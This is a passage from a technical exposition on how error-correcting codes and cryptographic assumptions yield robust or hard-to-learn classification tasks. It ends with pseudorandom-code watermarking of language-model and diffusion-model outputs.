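3. If y = 1, let σ be a valid signature of x. If y = 0, let σ be a random string of the same length that is not a valid signature of x.
4. Output [x], n copies of σ, and [vk].

The classifier decodes x and the key, and outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is a valid signature. Without an attack, it never makes a mistake.

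If an efficient attacker makes at most er·n changes, the decoder still recovers x and the key. To change a label of 1, the attacker would have to corrupt all n copies of the signature, which takes at least n changes. To change a label of 0, it would have to produce a valid signature of x without having seen one. It can do neither, so its chance of winning is negligible. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one of the copies, which takes at most ℓ changes. Every input then gets the label 1, and since half of them should get 0, the classifier is right only half the time.

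The guarantee tolerates changes to a much smaller share of the input than in Construction 7. With n = 10,000 and the same signature length and code as before, the input has 2 × 10,000 + 10,000 × 256 = 2,580,000 bits. The efficient attacker's budget of 1,000 changes is about 0.04% of that, compared with 9% for the signed image. In general the share is er/(2 + ℓ), which tends to zero as the signatures get longer. The construction uses more copies of the signature than it needs, since 1,001 would be enough to survive 1,000 changes, but even with 1,001 the budget would be only 0.36% of the input.

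A more serious weakness is that a small change to the classifier removes the gap between the two kinds of attacker. Suppose it outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid. An attacker with 1,000 changes can alter at most 1,000 of the 10,000 copies, so it can't change the majority, even with unlimited computing time. The new classifier is efficient and withstands every attacker limited to 1,000 changes, but 10,000 copies of the label bit would work as well as the signatures.

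So Theorem 14 in the preprint, which states the result for Construction 13, is correct but gives little information about the task. The unbounded attacker succeeds because the classifier accepts a single valid copy. Garg and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a gap for one classifier doesn't rule out robust classifiers for the same problem, and Construction 13 is a clear example. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* later uses a list-decodable code to build a task where the classifier recovers the label and the gap doesn't depend on a poor choice of classifier.

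The result also depends on the definition of a successful attack. After the forgery, the input contains one valid signature and 9,999 invalid ones, a combination that the task never generates. Garg and colleagues count the output 1 as an error because the original label was 0. The alternative is to compare the output with the correct label of the changed input, but it isn't clear what that label would be.

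### Why the gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, Theorem 18 in the preprint. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones against the classifiers that some efficient learner produces, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average. "Hard on average" here means that an efficient procedure can generate problems that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability. The theorem assumes that one can efficiently draw examples from the task and check whether the distance between two inputs is within the budget.

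The problems come from the robustness game. The procedure trains a classifier and draws a fresh example (x, y). The problem is then to find an input x′ within the budget that the classifier mislabels without raising a flag. A proposed x′ is easy to check, so a standard technique can turn the problem into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when such an x′ exists.

For instance, suppose unbounded attackers win 90% of the time and efficient ones at most 2%. Then 90% of the formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most 2% of all the formulas. To get problems that almost always have a solution, the procedure combines many formulas and requires solutions to at least 46% of them, halfway between the two figures. An efficient algorithm that almost always met this requirement would also solve more than 2% of single formulas. The procedure then bundles many of these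 combined problems together, so that an efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of solving them all.

So if NP had no such problems, efficient attackers would find misclassified inputs almost as often as they exist, for every task that meets the theorem's conditions. No training method could then exploit the limit on the attacker's computation.

The converse is stronger for codes than for classifiers. Silbak and Wichs show that their randomized codes, which need one-way functions, also imply them. The classifier constructions use one-way functions too, but Theorem 18 yields only problems that are hard on average, and nobody knows how to build one-way functions from those alone.

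Whoever evaluates a one-way function knows an input that gives the output, because they chose it. A sender who encodes a message also knows the input, which is why a code can serve as a one-way function. The procedure in Theorem 18, however, generates a problem without a solution. To supply one, it would have to find the misclassified input x′ itself. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness implies one-way functions or other useful cryptographic tools.

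## A signed label inside a list-decodable code

The two tasks of Garg and colleagues each have a drawback. In Construction 7, an efficient attacker can make the classifier reject an input by changing a single bit. In Construction 13, a majority vote closes the gap between efficient and unbounded attackers. Part 2 of *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, by the same four researchers and Mingyuan Wang, removes both drawbacks by putting Micali and colleagues' method of signing and list decoding inside a classification task. In the new task, the classifier always gives a label, and the gap holds for every classifier below a certain size.

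Size here means the number of parameters, the bits that the learner stores in the classifier after training. A learner uses at most p bits of parameters if it can output at most 2^p different classifiers. Part 2 needs a limit on size because, for the task in that part, a large enough classifier withstands even unbounded attackers.

### A signed bit

In the simplest version of the task, each input has the form ([vk], b, σ). The bit b is random and is also the label, σ is a signature on b under a fresh key, and [vk] is the encoded verification key.

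Leslie Lamport proposed a simple scheme for signing a single bit in the 1970s. The signing key consists of two random strings, r₀ and r₁, and the verification key is f(r₀) and f(r₁), where f is a one-way function. The signature on a bit b is r_b. To sign the opposite bit, an attacker would have to invert f.

If an efficient attacker flips b, the signature σ no longer matches it and the classifier raises the flag ⋆. An unbounded attacker can flip b and replace σ with a valid signature on the new bit. The result looks just like a genuine input with the other label, so a classifier that is right about untouched inputs is wrong about these. No choice of classifier closes this gap between efficient and unbounded attackers. However, the gap does not depend on the classifier's size, and the classifier still has to reject inputs.

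### A masked copy of the label

To make the classifier's size matter, the paper adds a second copy of the label that only a large classifier can recover. All inputs share one long random string P, and each input includes a fresh random string u of the same length and the masked bit b ⊕ ⟨u, P⟩. The term ⟨u, P⟩ is the sum, modulo 2, of the bits of P at the positions where u has a 1. For example, if P = 10110 and u = 01100, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, and a label of 0 is stored as 1. An ordinary error-correcting code protects both u and the masked bit.

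A classifier that stores P can remove the mask and read the label without using the signature, so even an unbounded attacker can't mislead it. A learner can work out P from labeled examples, because each one gives it a linear equation in the bits of P. The masked bit looks random to a classifier that stores much less than P.

In this version, u is as long as P, so the classifier is large only because the inputs are large. The paper avoids this with a sampler, a fixed public procedure that uses a short random seed to select a few positions of a long string. The long string, now called s, has α bits, where α can be any polynomial in n. The paper gives n^50 as one example. The seed u selects n of these bits, and a second random string v of n bits determines which of those go into the sum.

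### Correcting instead of rejecting

The last change removes the flag. Instead of including b and σ as they are, the task encodes them together with a list-decodable code. The full task is Construction 27 in the preprint. It generates each example as follows:

1. Draw the seed u, the string v and the label b at random.
2. Generate a fresh signing key and verification key vk, and sign b, which gives σ.
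3. Encode (b, σ) with a Reed–Solomon code of rate R below 1/4. The result is a block of n symbols.
4. Compute the masked bit, which is b plus the sum of the bits of s that u and v select.
5. Encode u, v, vk and the masked bit separately, using codes that each correct more than (1 − √R)n errors.
6. Output the four encoded strings and the block, with the label b.

The attacker may change up to (1 − √R)n symbols anywhere in the input. This is the number of errors that the Reed–Solomon list decoder can handle, so the classifier can work like the receiver in Micali and colleagues' scheme:

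1. Decode vk.
2. List decode the block, which gives a list of bits with signatures.
3. Check each signature with vk, and output the bit whose signature is valid.

If no signature is valid, the classifier outputs a random bit. If several are valid, it picks one arbitrarily. It needs no counter, because a signature from another input does not verify under this input's key.

The true pair (b, σ) is always on the list, so the classifier can be wrong only if the list also contains a valid signature on 1 − b. As in the earlier proofs, a forger could use an efficient attacker that often caused this to forge a signature. Given vk, b and σ, the forger would draw u and v, build the rest of the input, run the attacker, and list decode the altered block to find the signature on 1 − b. The signature scheme therefore only has to stop a forger who sees one signature on one bit from signing the other bit.

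By Theorem 28, a learner that uses no examples and stores no parameters produces a classifier that efficient attackers with a budget of (1 − √R)n defeat with only negligible probability. No training is necessary because every input contains its own label in a public code. The theorem is essentially Micali and colleagues' result for a one-bit message, with a fresh key for each message.

### The unbounded attack

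Theorem 29 concerns attackers with unlimited computing time and the same budget. Against them, no learner that stores at most α/2 bits can get the error below 1/3, however many examples it sees and however long it computes. The attack works as follows:

1. Decode the block to find b.
2. Try every possible signature until one is valid for 1 − b.
3. Encode 1 − b and the forged signature with the same Reed–Solomon code.
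4. Choose half of the block's n positions at random, and overwrite them with the symbols of the forged codeword.

The block is now an even mixture of a codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1, and it would look the same if the original label had been the other one. The verification key doesn't depend on b either, so only the masked bit still contains information about the label.

A classifier with α/2 stored bits can't use that information. The string s started out completely random, so at least about α/2 bits of uncertainty about it remain. The sampler roughly preserves the proportion of uncertainty, and the proof shows that the n selected bits together still contain more than n/5 bits of it. The leftover hash lemma then implies that the sum of a random subset of these bits is almost a fair coin flip, even to someone who knows the subset. Suppose the classifier stores exactly half of s, and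 n = 1,600. Each selected bit has about a 1/4 chance of being both included in the sum by v and missing from the classifier's storage, so the chance that the classifier has stored every bit in the sum is about (3/4)^1600, or 10^−200. The classifier's error is close to 1/2, which leaves a margin over the theorem's bound of 1/3.

The attack changes n/2 symbols, so its budget of (1 − √R)n must be at least n/2. This requires R ≤ 1/4, and the paper uses R strictly below 1/4. At R = 1/2, the budget would be only 0.29n, which is too small for the attacker to create an even mixture.

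The classifier of Theorem 28 fails even sooner against an unbounded attacker. At R = 1/16 and n = 1,600, overwriting 400 symbols is enough to put the forged codeword on the list, and the classifier may then pick the wrong one. A better classifier, which picks the codeword closer to the received block, would still be right at that point but fails once the attacker overwrites 800 symbols, when the two codewords are equally close. Construction 13 had the same problem, but there the better classifier stayed correct for the attacker's whole budget.

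### What the limit on computation gains

At R = 1/16 and n = 1,600, an ordinary decoder corrects 750 errors without using the signature. The following table shows how well the best classifier of each kind does, omitting negligible error probabilities.

| Symbols the attacker may change | Nothing stored, efficient attacker | Nothing stored, unbounded attacker | All of s stored, unbounded attacker |
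|---|---|---|---|
| up to 750 | correct | correct | correct |
| 800 to 1,200 | correct | wrong about half the time | correct |

For a classifier that stores nothing, limiting the attacker's computation raises the number of changes it can tolerate from 750 to 1,200, a factor of 1.6. For a code of rate R, this factor is (1 − √R) / ((1 − R)/2) = 2/(1 + √R), which is always below 2. The gap is much larger for Construction 7, because an unbounded attacker may need to change only a vanishing share of the input.

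The string s also seems an artificial reason for a classifier to be large. Its only purpose is to mask a second copy of the label, and the classifier that withstands efficient attackers never uses it. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* acknowledges that its results don't extend to all learning problems and leaves open whether anything similar happens in real ones. The published version numbers the construction and theorems 16, 17 and 18.

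### The budget as a share of the input

At R = 1/16, the budget of 0.75n errors is much less than three quarters of the input, because n is the length of the block alone and the input also contains four encoded strings. To correct 0.75n errors, a code needs codewords that differ in more than 1.5n places, so each of these strings, even the encoding of the masked bit, must have more than 1.5n symbols.

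| Part of the input | Symbols, as a multiple of n | Symbols for n = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded seed u | more than 1.5 | at least 2,401 |
| Encoded string v | more than 1.5 | at least 2,401 |
| Encoded verification key | more than 1.5 | at least 2,401 |
| Encoded masked bit | more than 1.5 | at least 2,401 |
| Block with label and signature | 1 | 1,600 |
| Whole input | more than 7 | at least 11,204 |

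The budget is therefore less than 0.75/7 of the input, or 10.7%. This limit changes little at other rates up to R = 1/4. With τ = 1 − √R, the limit is τ/(1 + 8τ) of the input, which is 10% at R = 1/4 and approaches 1/9 as R goes to zero.

The share is even smaller when counted in bits. A Reed–Solomon code of this length needs symbols of about 12 bits, and flipping one bit corrupts the whole symbol. The guarantee covers any 1,200 bit flips out of at least 134,448, which is less than 1%.

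Much of this loss is avoidable. Encoding u, v, vk and the masked bit together as one string would take only a little more than 1.5n symbols. The whole input would then have about 2.5n symbols, and the budget would be almost 30% of that. With lower rates, the share would approach 1/3.

### Why no task can tolerate changes to half the input

No redesign could raise the share to one half, even against efficient attackers. The reason is the replay attack that defeats codes without memory above an error rate of 1/2, with a fresh example in place of the old codeword. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, that each input has N positions, and that the attacker can draw examples from the distribution, as the definitions in both papers allow. An attacker with a budget of N/2 can then splice two examples together:

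1. Given an input x with label y, draw fresh examples until one of them, x′, has the other label. This takes two draws on average.
2. Flip a coin. On heads, replace the right half of x with the right half of x′. On tails, replace the left half instead.

Either way, the attacker changes at most N/2 positions. The classifier receives one half of an example with label 0 and one half of an example with label 1, arranged as follows:

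| Coin | True label 0 | True label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | left half from a 0, right half from a 1 | left half from a 1, right half from a 0 |
| Tails | left half from a 1, right half from a 0 | left half from a 0, right half from a 1 |

Both arrangements are equally likely under either label, and in both columns the two examples are independent draws from their own classes. The spliced input therefore has exactly the same distribution whether the true label is 0 or 1, so any classifier that has to choose a label is wrong half the time. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, and neither does storing s or a secret key.

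If the labels aren't equally common, the attacker can splice every input that has the rarer label and just enough of the others to make both labels equally common among the spliced inputs. When the rarer label has probability q, this causes an error rate of at least q. A classifier that always gave the more common label would have an error rate of q.

A more general theorem, from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), gives the same limit for unbounded attackers. It concerns pairings of the inputs labelled 0 with those labelled 1. An attacker can confuse a pair if some altered input is within reach of both members. Let c be the smallest share of pairs, over all possible pairings, that the attacker can't confuse. If the labels are equally common, the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack is (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.3,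 for example, it is 35%. In general, an attacker may need a lot of computation to find the best pairing. But with a budget of N/2 the attacker can confuse every pair, so c = 0 and any pairing is as good as any other. An efficient attacker can therefore pair inputs at random and still cause the maximum error of 1/2.

For binary inputs with many labels, the limit is lower. With ten equally common labels, the counting argument behind the Plotkin bound shows that two random examples with different labels differ in at most 5/9 of their positions on average. An attacker who can change slightly more than half that many positions, about 28% of the input, therefore has a noticeable chance of reaching a midpoint between two such examples and causing an error.

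With two labels, a designer can build a task that tolerates changes to any share of the input below one half without using cryptography. Each input is its label repeated N times, for a large enough N, and the classifier takes a majority vote. Codes benefit from cryptography because they have to fit many messages into the same space, which forces some codewords close together. A label is a single bit, so a designer who is free to choose the inputs can keep the two classes as far apart as possible. Cryptography can therefore increase the tolerable share of changes only in tasks where the designer can't freely choose the inputs.

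## Codes that make robust classifiers hard to learn

In the signature tasks of Garg and colleagues, limiting the attacker's computing time helps the classifier. Other tasks limit the learner, the algorithm that produces a classifier from examples. A robust classifier exists for these tasks, but either no efficient learner can find it or the classifier takes far more storage than the task should need.

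*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible explanations for why small changes fool every classifier that people know how to train. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too many examples, it may take too much computation, or nobody may have found the right algorithm yet.

Bubeck and colleagues give evidence against the second explanation, that robust learning needs too many examples. If some classifier in a finite set is robust, a learner with unlimited time can find one nearly as good by choosing the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes under attack on the training examples. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set, so 2^1000 candidates require roughly a thousand examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the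 worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Computation remains a possible obstacle, and Bubeck and colleagues also built tasks in which it is the only one.

### Random strings and pseudorandom ones

The relevant task first appeared in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), by the same four researchers. It uses a pseudorandom generator that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published in 1986. The generator uses a number N, the product of two large primes of a suitable form. It starts with a random number and repeatedly squares it, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a version that outputs the last number in full and one bit of each earlier number,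 such as whether it is odd.

With N = 77 and a starting value of 3, repeated squaring modulo N gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. The output is the last bits of the first three numbers, 1, 0 and 0, followed by the number 25. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can run this backwards. Of the four square roots of 25 modulo 77, only 16 is a square modulo 77. The same step leads from 16 to 4 and from 4 to 9, which recovers the output bits in reverse order, 0, 0 and 1. A long random string almost never passes this test, since its bits would have to match by chance.

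The two primes are a trapdoor, a secret that makes it easy to tell the generator's output from a random string. Without them, no efficient algorithm can do this, assuming that squares modulo N are hard to recognise (the quadratic residuosity assumption).

The classification task has two kinds of input:

- With label 0, the input is the bit 0 followed by an output of the generator.
- With label 1, the input is the bit 1 followed by a random string.

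A learner that reads the first bit is always right, but an attacker can defeat it by setting that bit to 0 in every input. The classifier then has to tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, and no efficient learner can produce a classifier that does so better than chance.

Even so, a very robust classifier exists. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and the generator has 2^500 possible outputs. Less than a billionth of the 2^1000 strings are within 100 bit changes of an output. A classifier with unlimited time could check whether an input is within 50 changes of an output, and it would almost never be wrong if the attacker changed up to 50 bits.

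### Why the trapdoor survives only a few flips

Bubeck and colleagues originally stated that a classifier given the two primes is both efficient and robust to large changes. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan pointed out that this argument has a gap, because the backwards test works only on an intact string. If the attacker flips one bit of the last number, the square roots lead to unrelated numbers, and a genuine output fails the test just as a random string would.

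The classifier can try to correct the flipped bits by testing every string close to the one it received. In a 1,000-bit string, there are about 166 million combinations for three flips, 10^23 for ten, and 10^85 for 50. Correcting c flips in n bits takes about n^c tests, which is polynomial for fixed c. The efficient classifier therefore tolerates any constant number of flips, but there is no known way to make it tolerate a number that grows with n. According to Degwekar and colleagues, it is a long-standing open question whether the primes help at all when only the last number is missing.

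An error-correcting code solves the problem. If the task encodes the generator's output and the random strings, the classifier can decode first and then run its test on the restored string. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the problem and this solution in their 2019 paper.

### A pseudorandom function inside a codeword

Once the task includes a code, the trapdoor generator is no longer needed, and Degwekar and colleagues replace it with a pseudorandom function F_k, which maps a string x to a single bit using a secret key k. Anyone with k can compute F_k(x) quickly. Without k, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F_k from a function whose values are independent coin flips, even after querying it at many points of the algorithm's choice. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions exist, and the existence of one-way functions is a weaker assumption than quadratic residuosity.

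The task fixes one random key k for all inputs and generates each example as follows:

1. Draw a label b and a string x at random.
2. Compute c = F_k(x) + b modulo 2, which is F_k(x) if b = 0 and the opposite bit if b = 1.
3. Encode (x, c) as a codeword of m bits, using a code that corrects m/8 errors.
4. Output b followed by the codeword, with the label b.

The first bit makes ordinary learning trivial, but a classifier that has k doesn't need that bit. The classifier decodes the rest of the input to get x and c, computes F_k(x), and outputs 0 if c equals F_k(x) and 1 if they differ. Its output is still correct after any m/8 changes to the input.

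A toy version can use the five-bit repetition code. Let x have two bits, and suppose F_k takes the values in the second column for the chosen key.

| x | F_k(x) | Input with label 0 | Input with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 00000 00000 11111 | 1 00000 00000 00000 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 00000 11111 00000 | 1 00000 11111 11111 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 11111 00000 00000 | 1 11111 00000 11111 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 11111 11111 11111 | 1 11111 11111 00000 |

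Suppose the attacker gets the input 1 11111 00000 11111 and changes it to 0 11111 00000 10111. A classifier that reads the first bit now wrongly outputs 0. The classifier with the key decodes x = 10 and c = 1, computes F_k(10) = 0, and correctly outputs 1.

The code is public, so a learner without the key can decode just as well. But if its training examples covered only 00, 01 and 11, it cannot determine F_k(10), and the decoded bit c = 1 fits either label. In the toy version, the training examples would soon include all four strings. If x has 200 bits, a test input almost certainly contains a string missing from the training examples.

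The proof that no efficient learner succeeds follows the same pattern as the proofs for codes. Suppose an efficient learner produced classifiers that were right noticeably more than half the time after the attacker had overwritten the first bit. To test whether an unknown function was pseudorandom or truly random, one could use it to build training examples, run the learner, and test the resulting classifier on fresh inputs. If the function were truly random, the classifier could only guess. Noticeably better results would therefore show that the function was pseudorandom, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones.

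The learner has enough data to determine the key but not enough time to find it. For a 128-bit key, each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, so about 160 examples almost certainly rule out all of them. But to find the right key, the learner would have to try up to 2^128 keys.

Degwekar and colleagues point out that better codes raise the tolerance from m/8 to nearly m/4. They also suggest, without writing out a proof, that list decoding and a longer pseudorandom output could raise it to nearly m/2, but the replay attack rules this out for binary inputs. Apart from the first bit, inputs with different labels look alike to efficient algorithms, so each position has about the same probability of being 1 under both labels. Two random inputs with different labels therefore differ in at most about m/2 positions on average. With a little more than m/4 changes to either input,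 an attacker can often produce the same midpoint, which even a classifier that has k must misclassify for one of the two.

### Functions that nobody can compute quickly

In another version, no efficient robust classifier exists. Preetum Nakkiran introduced it in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), and Degwekar and colleagues include it in their joint paper. It replaces F_k with a function g that no key makes easy to compute. The function is hard on average, meaning that no efficient program can compute g(x) for a random x noticeably better than by guessing.

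The rest of the task stays the same. The first bit reveals the label, but if an attacker overwrites it, the classifier has to compute g(x). A classifier with unlimited time can decode x and do this, so it tolerates m/8 changes as before. Nakkiran's version also has a simple classifier that withstands random noise, so only deliberately chosen changes cause difficulty in that version.

This result needs no unproved assumption. A function g whose values are random coin flips is almost certainly hard on average, because there are far more functions than short programs. But the generator of the examples also has to compute g, which takes too long. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with a one-way function f that never maps two strings to the same output. The generator draws a random string r, then encodes f(r) together with the sum of the label b and a bit that is easy to compute from r but hard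 to compute from f(r). The generator can produce examples easily because it has r, which the classifier is not given.

Bubeck and colleagues had made a similar observation in 2018. If the pseudorandom generator has no trapdoor, the robust classifier still exists, but nobody can run it efficiently.

### Codewords that disappear in noise

In the tasks so far, the code is added to a separate hard problem. In another task by Degwekar and colleagues, the hard problem is decoding itself. The code is linear, meaning the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Inputs with label 0 are random codewords and inputs with label 1 are codewords with every bit flipped, with no extra bit to reveal the label.

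A parity check is a set of positions at which the bits of every codeword add up to 0 modulo 2. If the set has an odd number of positions, flipping every bit of a codeword changes the sum to 1, so one such check separates the two labels. A learner can find such a check from examples by solving linear equations.

This classifier is fragile because a typical check covers about half the positions. Once an attacker flips a few random bits, the check's result is no better than a coin toss. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient classifier can avoid this problem, because noisy codewords of a random linear code are computationally indistinguishable from random strings. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so the two classes look the same to any efficient algorithm.

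The designer of the task, however, can build the code around n short checks, each covering only t positions, where t is an odd number close to √n/3. Codewords have m = 8n bits. For example, if n = 3,600, codewords have 28,800 bits and each check covers 19 of them. With overwhelming probability for large n, no position belongs to more than t checks. In that case, an attacker who flips √n = 60 bits makes at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks give the wrong result. At least 2,460 checks are still right, so a classifier that knows the short checks can get the correct answer by majority vote.

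A learner can't find the short checks, because under the LPN assumption the code looks like any other random linear code. The attacker in the proof flips just t random bits, 19 in the example, and no efficiently learned classifier does better than chance.

The tolerance of √n changes is about 0.35√m, much less than m/8. In the example, it is 0.2% of the bits, while a classifier with unlimited time could handle changes to 10% of them. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no efficient classifier can do so at that noise level, even if someone with unlimited time prepared it for this particular code.

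This task has the advantage that the two classes are otherwise easy to learn. After enough examples, an efficient learner can produce new inputs of either class, which it can't do in the task with the pseudorandom function. Degwekar and colleagues also find the task more natural, though they call this a subjective judgement. People had at least studied how to separate noisy codewords from random strings before anyone asked about robust classifiers.

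### A masked codeword and the size of the classifier

Part 1 of *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* describes a task that efficient learners can learn robustly, but only by storing much more than an unbounded learner would. It uses two long strings, P with α bits and Q with β bits. Each is the output of a pseudorandom generator on its own seed of λ bits, and both strings are the same for all inputs. Leaving out the sampler that keeps the inputs small, as in Part 2, each input has two parts:

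- a random message w of Rn symbols, without any protection;
- the n-symbol Reed–Solomon codeword of w, with symbols from Q added to it as a mask.

The label is ⟨w, P⟩, the sum modulo 2 of the bits of P that w selects. A classifier that only handles unchanged inputs can read w directly, so it needs to store only P. A robust classifier can't rely on w, because the attacker may overwrite it. It has to remove the mask from the codeword and decode it, so it needs to store Q as well.

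The mask works like the one in Lipton's scrambling, except that it hides the message from a classifier rather than a channel. For example, suppose n = 1,000 and R = 1/5, so that w has 200 symbols and the code corrects 400 errors. An attacker with a budget of 400 overwrites all of w with random symbols and puts random symbols in 200 places of the masked codeword. A classifier that stores Q removes the mask, corrects the 200 errors and recovers w, but the whole input looks random to a classifier that stores much less than Q.

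An efficient learner can find both strings. Each training example shows w, so the learner can encode w and subtract that from the masked codeword, which leaves symbols of Q. The labels give linear equations for the bits of P. But the learner can't compress the strings back into their seeds. If it could, it could tell them from truly random strings, which have no short description.

Suppose each seed has 256 bits, P has a million and Q has a billion. An unbounded learner can search for the two seeds and store them in 512 bits of parameters, which is enough even for a robust classifier. An efficient learner that stores half a million bits or fewer has an error of at least 1/3 even without an attack. To be robust, it has to store at least on the order of β/log λ bits, which is nearly the length of Q. α and β can be any polynomials in λ, so robustness can multiply the size of the classifier by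 a very large factor.

### Why these tasks don't protect a classifier

The attacks in this section take almost no computation. The attacker overwrites one bit with 0 or changes random positions, without solving a hard problem or looking at the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues define a task as hard to learn robustly if one efficient attack works against every classifier that an efficient learner can produce. Assuming that attackers are efficient therefore doesn't help anyone who has to learn such a task from examples. The hard problem in these tasks keeps the learner from finding the robust classifier, whereas the signature tasks use one to stop attackers from finding misclassified inputs.

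| Task | What the code does | Which classifiers are robust | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor generator, with a code added | restores the string so that the backwards test works | those that hold the two primes | a constant fraction of the input |
| Pseudorandom function | restores x and c | those that hold k | m/8 |
| Function that is hard on average | restores x and c | only those with unlimited time | m/8 |
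| Noisy codewords | keeps the classes apart, but hides them once there is noise | those that hold the short checks | about 0.35√m |
| Masked codeword | carries a second copy of w | those that store P and Q, or their two seeds | (1 − R)n/2 symbols |

The tasks use classical codes, which correct every pattern of errors up to their limit, so a classifier with the secret is robust even against computationally unbounded attackers. None of the tasks uses a code that takes advantage of the channel's computational limits to correct more errors. The designer could give the user the secret, but that would amount to handing over a finished classifier.

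All of these tasks are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any such task yields one-way functions, and they would be surprised if image classification yielded them.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. In its setting, an efficient algorithm can learn classes of robust functions and produce a classifier about as accurate as the best function in the class. But this classifier may not be robust, just as the one that reads the first bit is not. It is still open whether there are classes of robust functions that efficient algorithms can learn only by producing non-robust classifiers.

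## Watermark detection and error-correcting output codes

The learning tasks built from codes are artificial, but researchers have also used codes in two kinds of practical classifier. One is a watermark detector, which decides whether a text or image came from a particular generative model. The model's owner can put a codeword into every output before anyone can tamper with it. The other is an image classifier whose network outputs a codeword for a class instead of a label. Here the attacker changes the image before the network computes the codeword, so the code's guarantee does not cover the attack.

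### Codewords that look random

A watermark should survive editing without making the model's output worse. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, achieve both with a pseudorandom code, which has a secret decoding key and three properties:

- Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell a collection of codewords from random strings.
- With the key, the decoder recognises a codeword even after a constant fraction of its bits have changed.
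- The decoder almost never accepts a string that has nothing to do with the key, such as a text that a person wrote.

Lipton's scrambled codewords also look random, but only if the sender uses a new part of the key for each one. A watermark detector has no record of which part the model used for a given text. Reusing one part would bias the first word of every response in the same direction, while using many parts would require the detector to try them all.

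Christ and Gunn instead use secret parity checks, as Degwekar and colleagues did in their task with noisy codewords, but here the checks are shorter still. The key is a list of random checks that each cover t positions, where t is proportional to log n. The encoder picks a random codeword that satisfies all of them and flips a small fraction of its bits, and the detector counts how many checks hold. In an unrelated string about half of them do. If a fraction p of a codeword's bits have flipped at random, each check holds with probability of about

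1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

With t = 3 and p = 0.2, each check holds with probability 60.8%. A detector with 1,000 checks would find about 608 that hold, compared with about 500 in an unrelated text, where the standard deviation is about 16.

Longer checks make detection harder. With t = 10, the probability is only 50.3%, and reliable detection takes about a million checks. A codeword can't have more independent checks than bits, so it would need to be more than a million bits long.

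Short checks are less secure, however, because anyone with enough codewords can try every set of t positions and see which sets add up to 0 too often. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that the most robust version of one image watermark uses checks of three positions. With 16,384 positions, as in the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1, there are about 700 billion such sets, few enough for a computer to search. When t is proportional to log n, the search takes more than polynomial time but far less than exponential.

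The codewords look random if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that LPN is hard even for algorithms that run for about 2^√n steps. The second combines ordinary LPN with the planted XOR assumption, under which no efficient algorithm can detect a short parity check hidden in an otherwise random linear code. One-way functions are enough for Micali and colleagues' signed codes but don't seem to be enough here. Christ and colleagues cite proofs that no generic construction can turn one-way functions, or even public-key encryption, into a pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant error rate.

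### Steering a model's choices

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible token and draws one at random. Christ and Gunn replace some of this randomness with a codeword. Suppose for simplicity that every token is a bit, that the model gives 1 the probability q, and that the next bit of the codeword is x. The model then chooses as follows:

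- If q is at most 1/2, it outputs 0 when x = 0. When x = 1, it outputs 1 with probability 2q and 0 otherwise.
- If q is above 1/2, it outputs 1 when x = 1. When x = 0, it outputs 0 with probability 2(1 − q) and 1 otherwise.

With q = 0.3, for example, x is 1 half the time, and when it is, the model outputs 1 with probability 0.6. The overall probability of a 1 is still 0.3, but the output matches the codeword 80% of the time.

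| Probability of the less likely bit | Share of outputs that differ from the codeword |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 49% |

The model therefore acts as a noisy channel even before anyone edits the text. The detector treats the text as the received word, so it needs neither the prompt nor the model. If sampling causes 20% errors and an editor then flips a random 10% of the bits, the total error rate is 26%. Text that the model can predict almost perfectly, such as a well-known quotation, carries hardly any watermark. Long texts contain many consecutive codewords, so the detector still finds the watermark in a cropped text if one codeword is sufficiently intact.

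Image models such as Stable Diffusion start from a long list of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) builds on a watermark in which the codeword sets the signs of these numbers and leaves their sizes random. The detector approximately reverses the generation process to recover the signs.

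### Attackers who see other outputs

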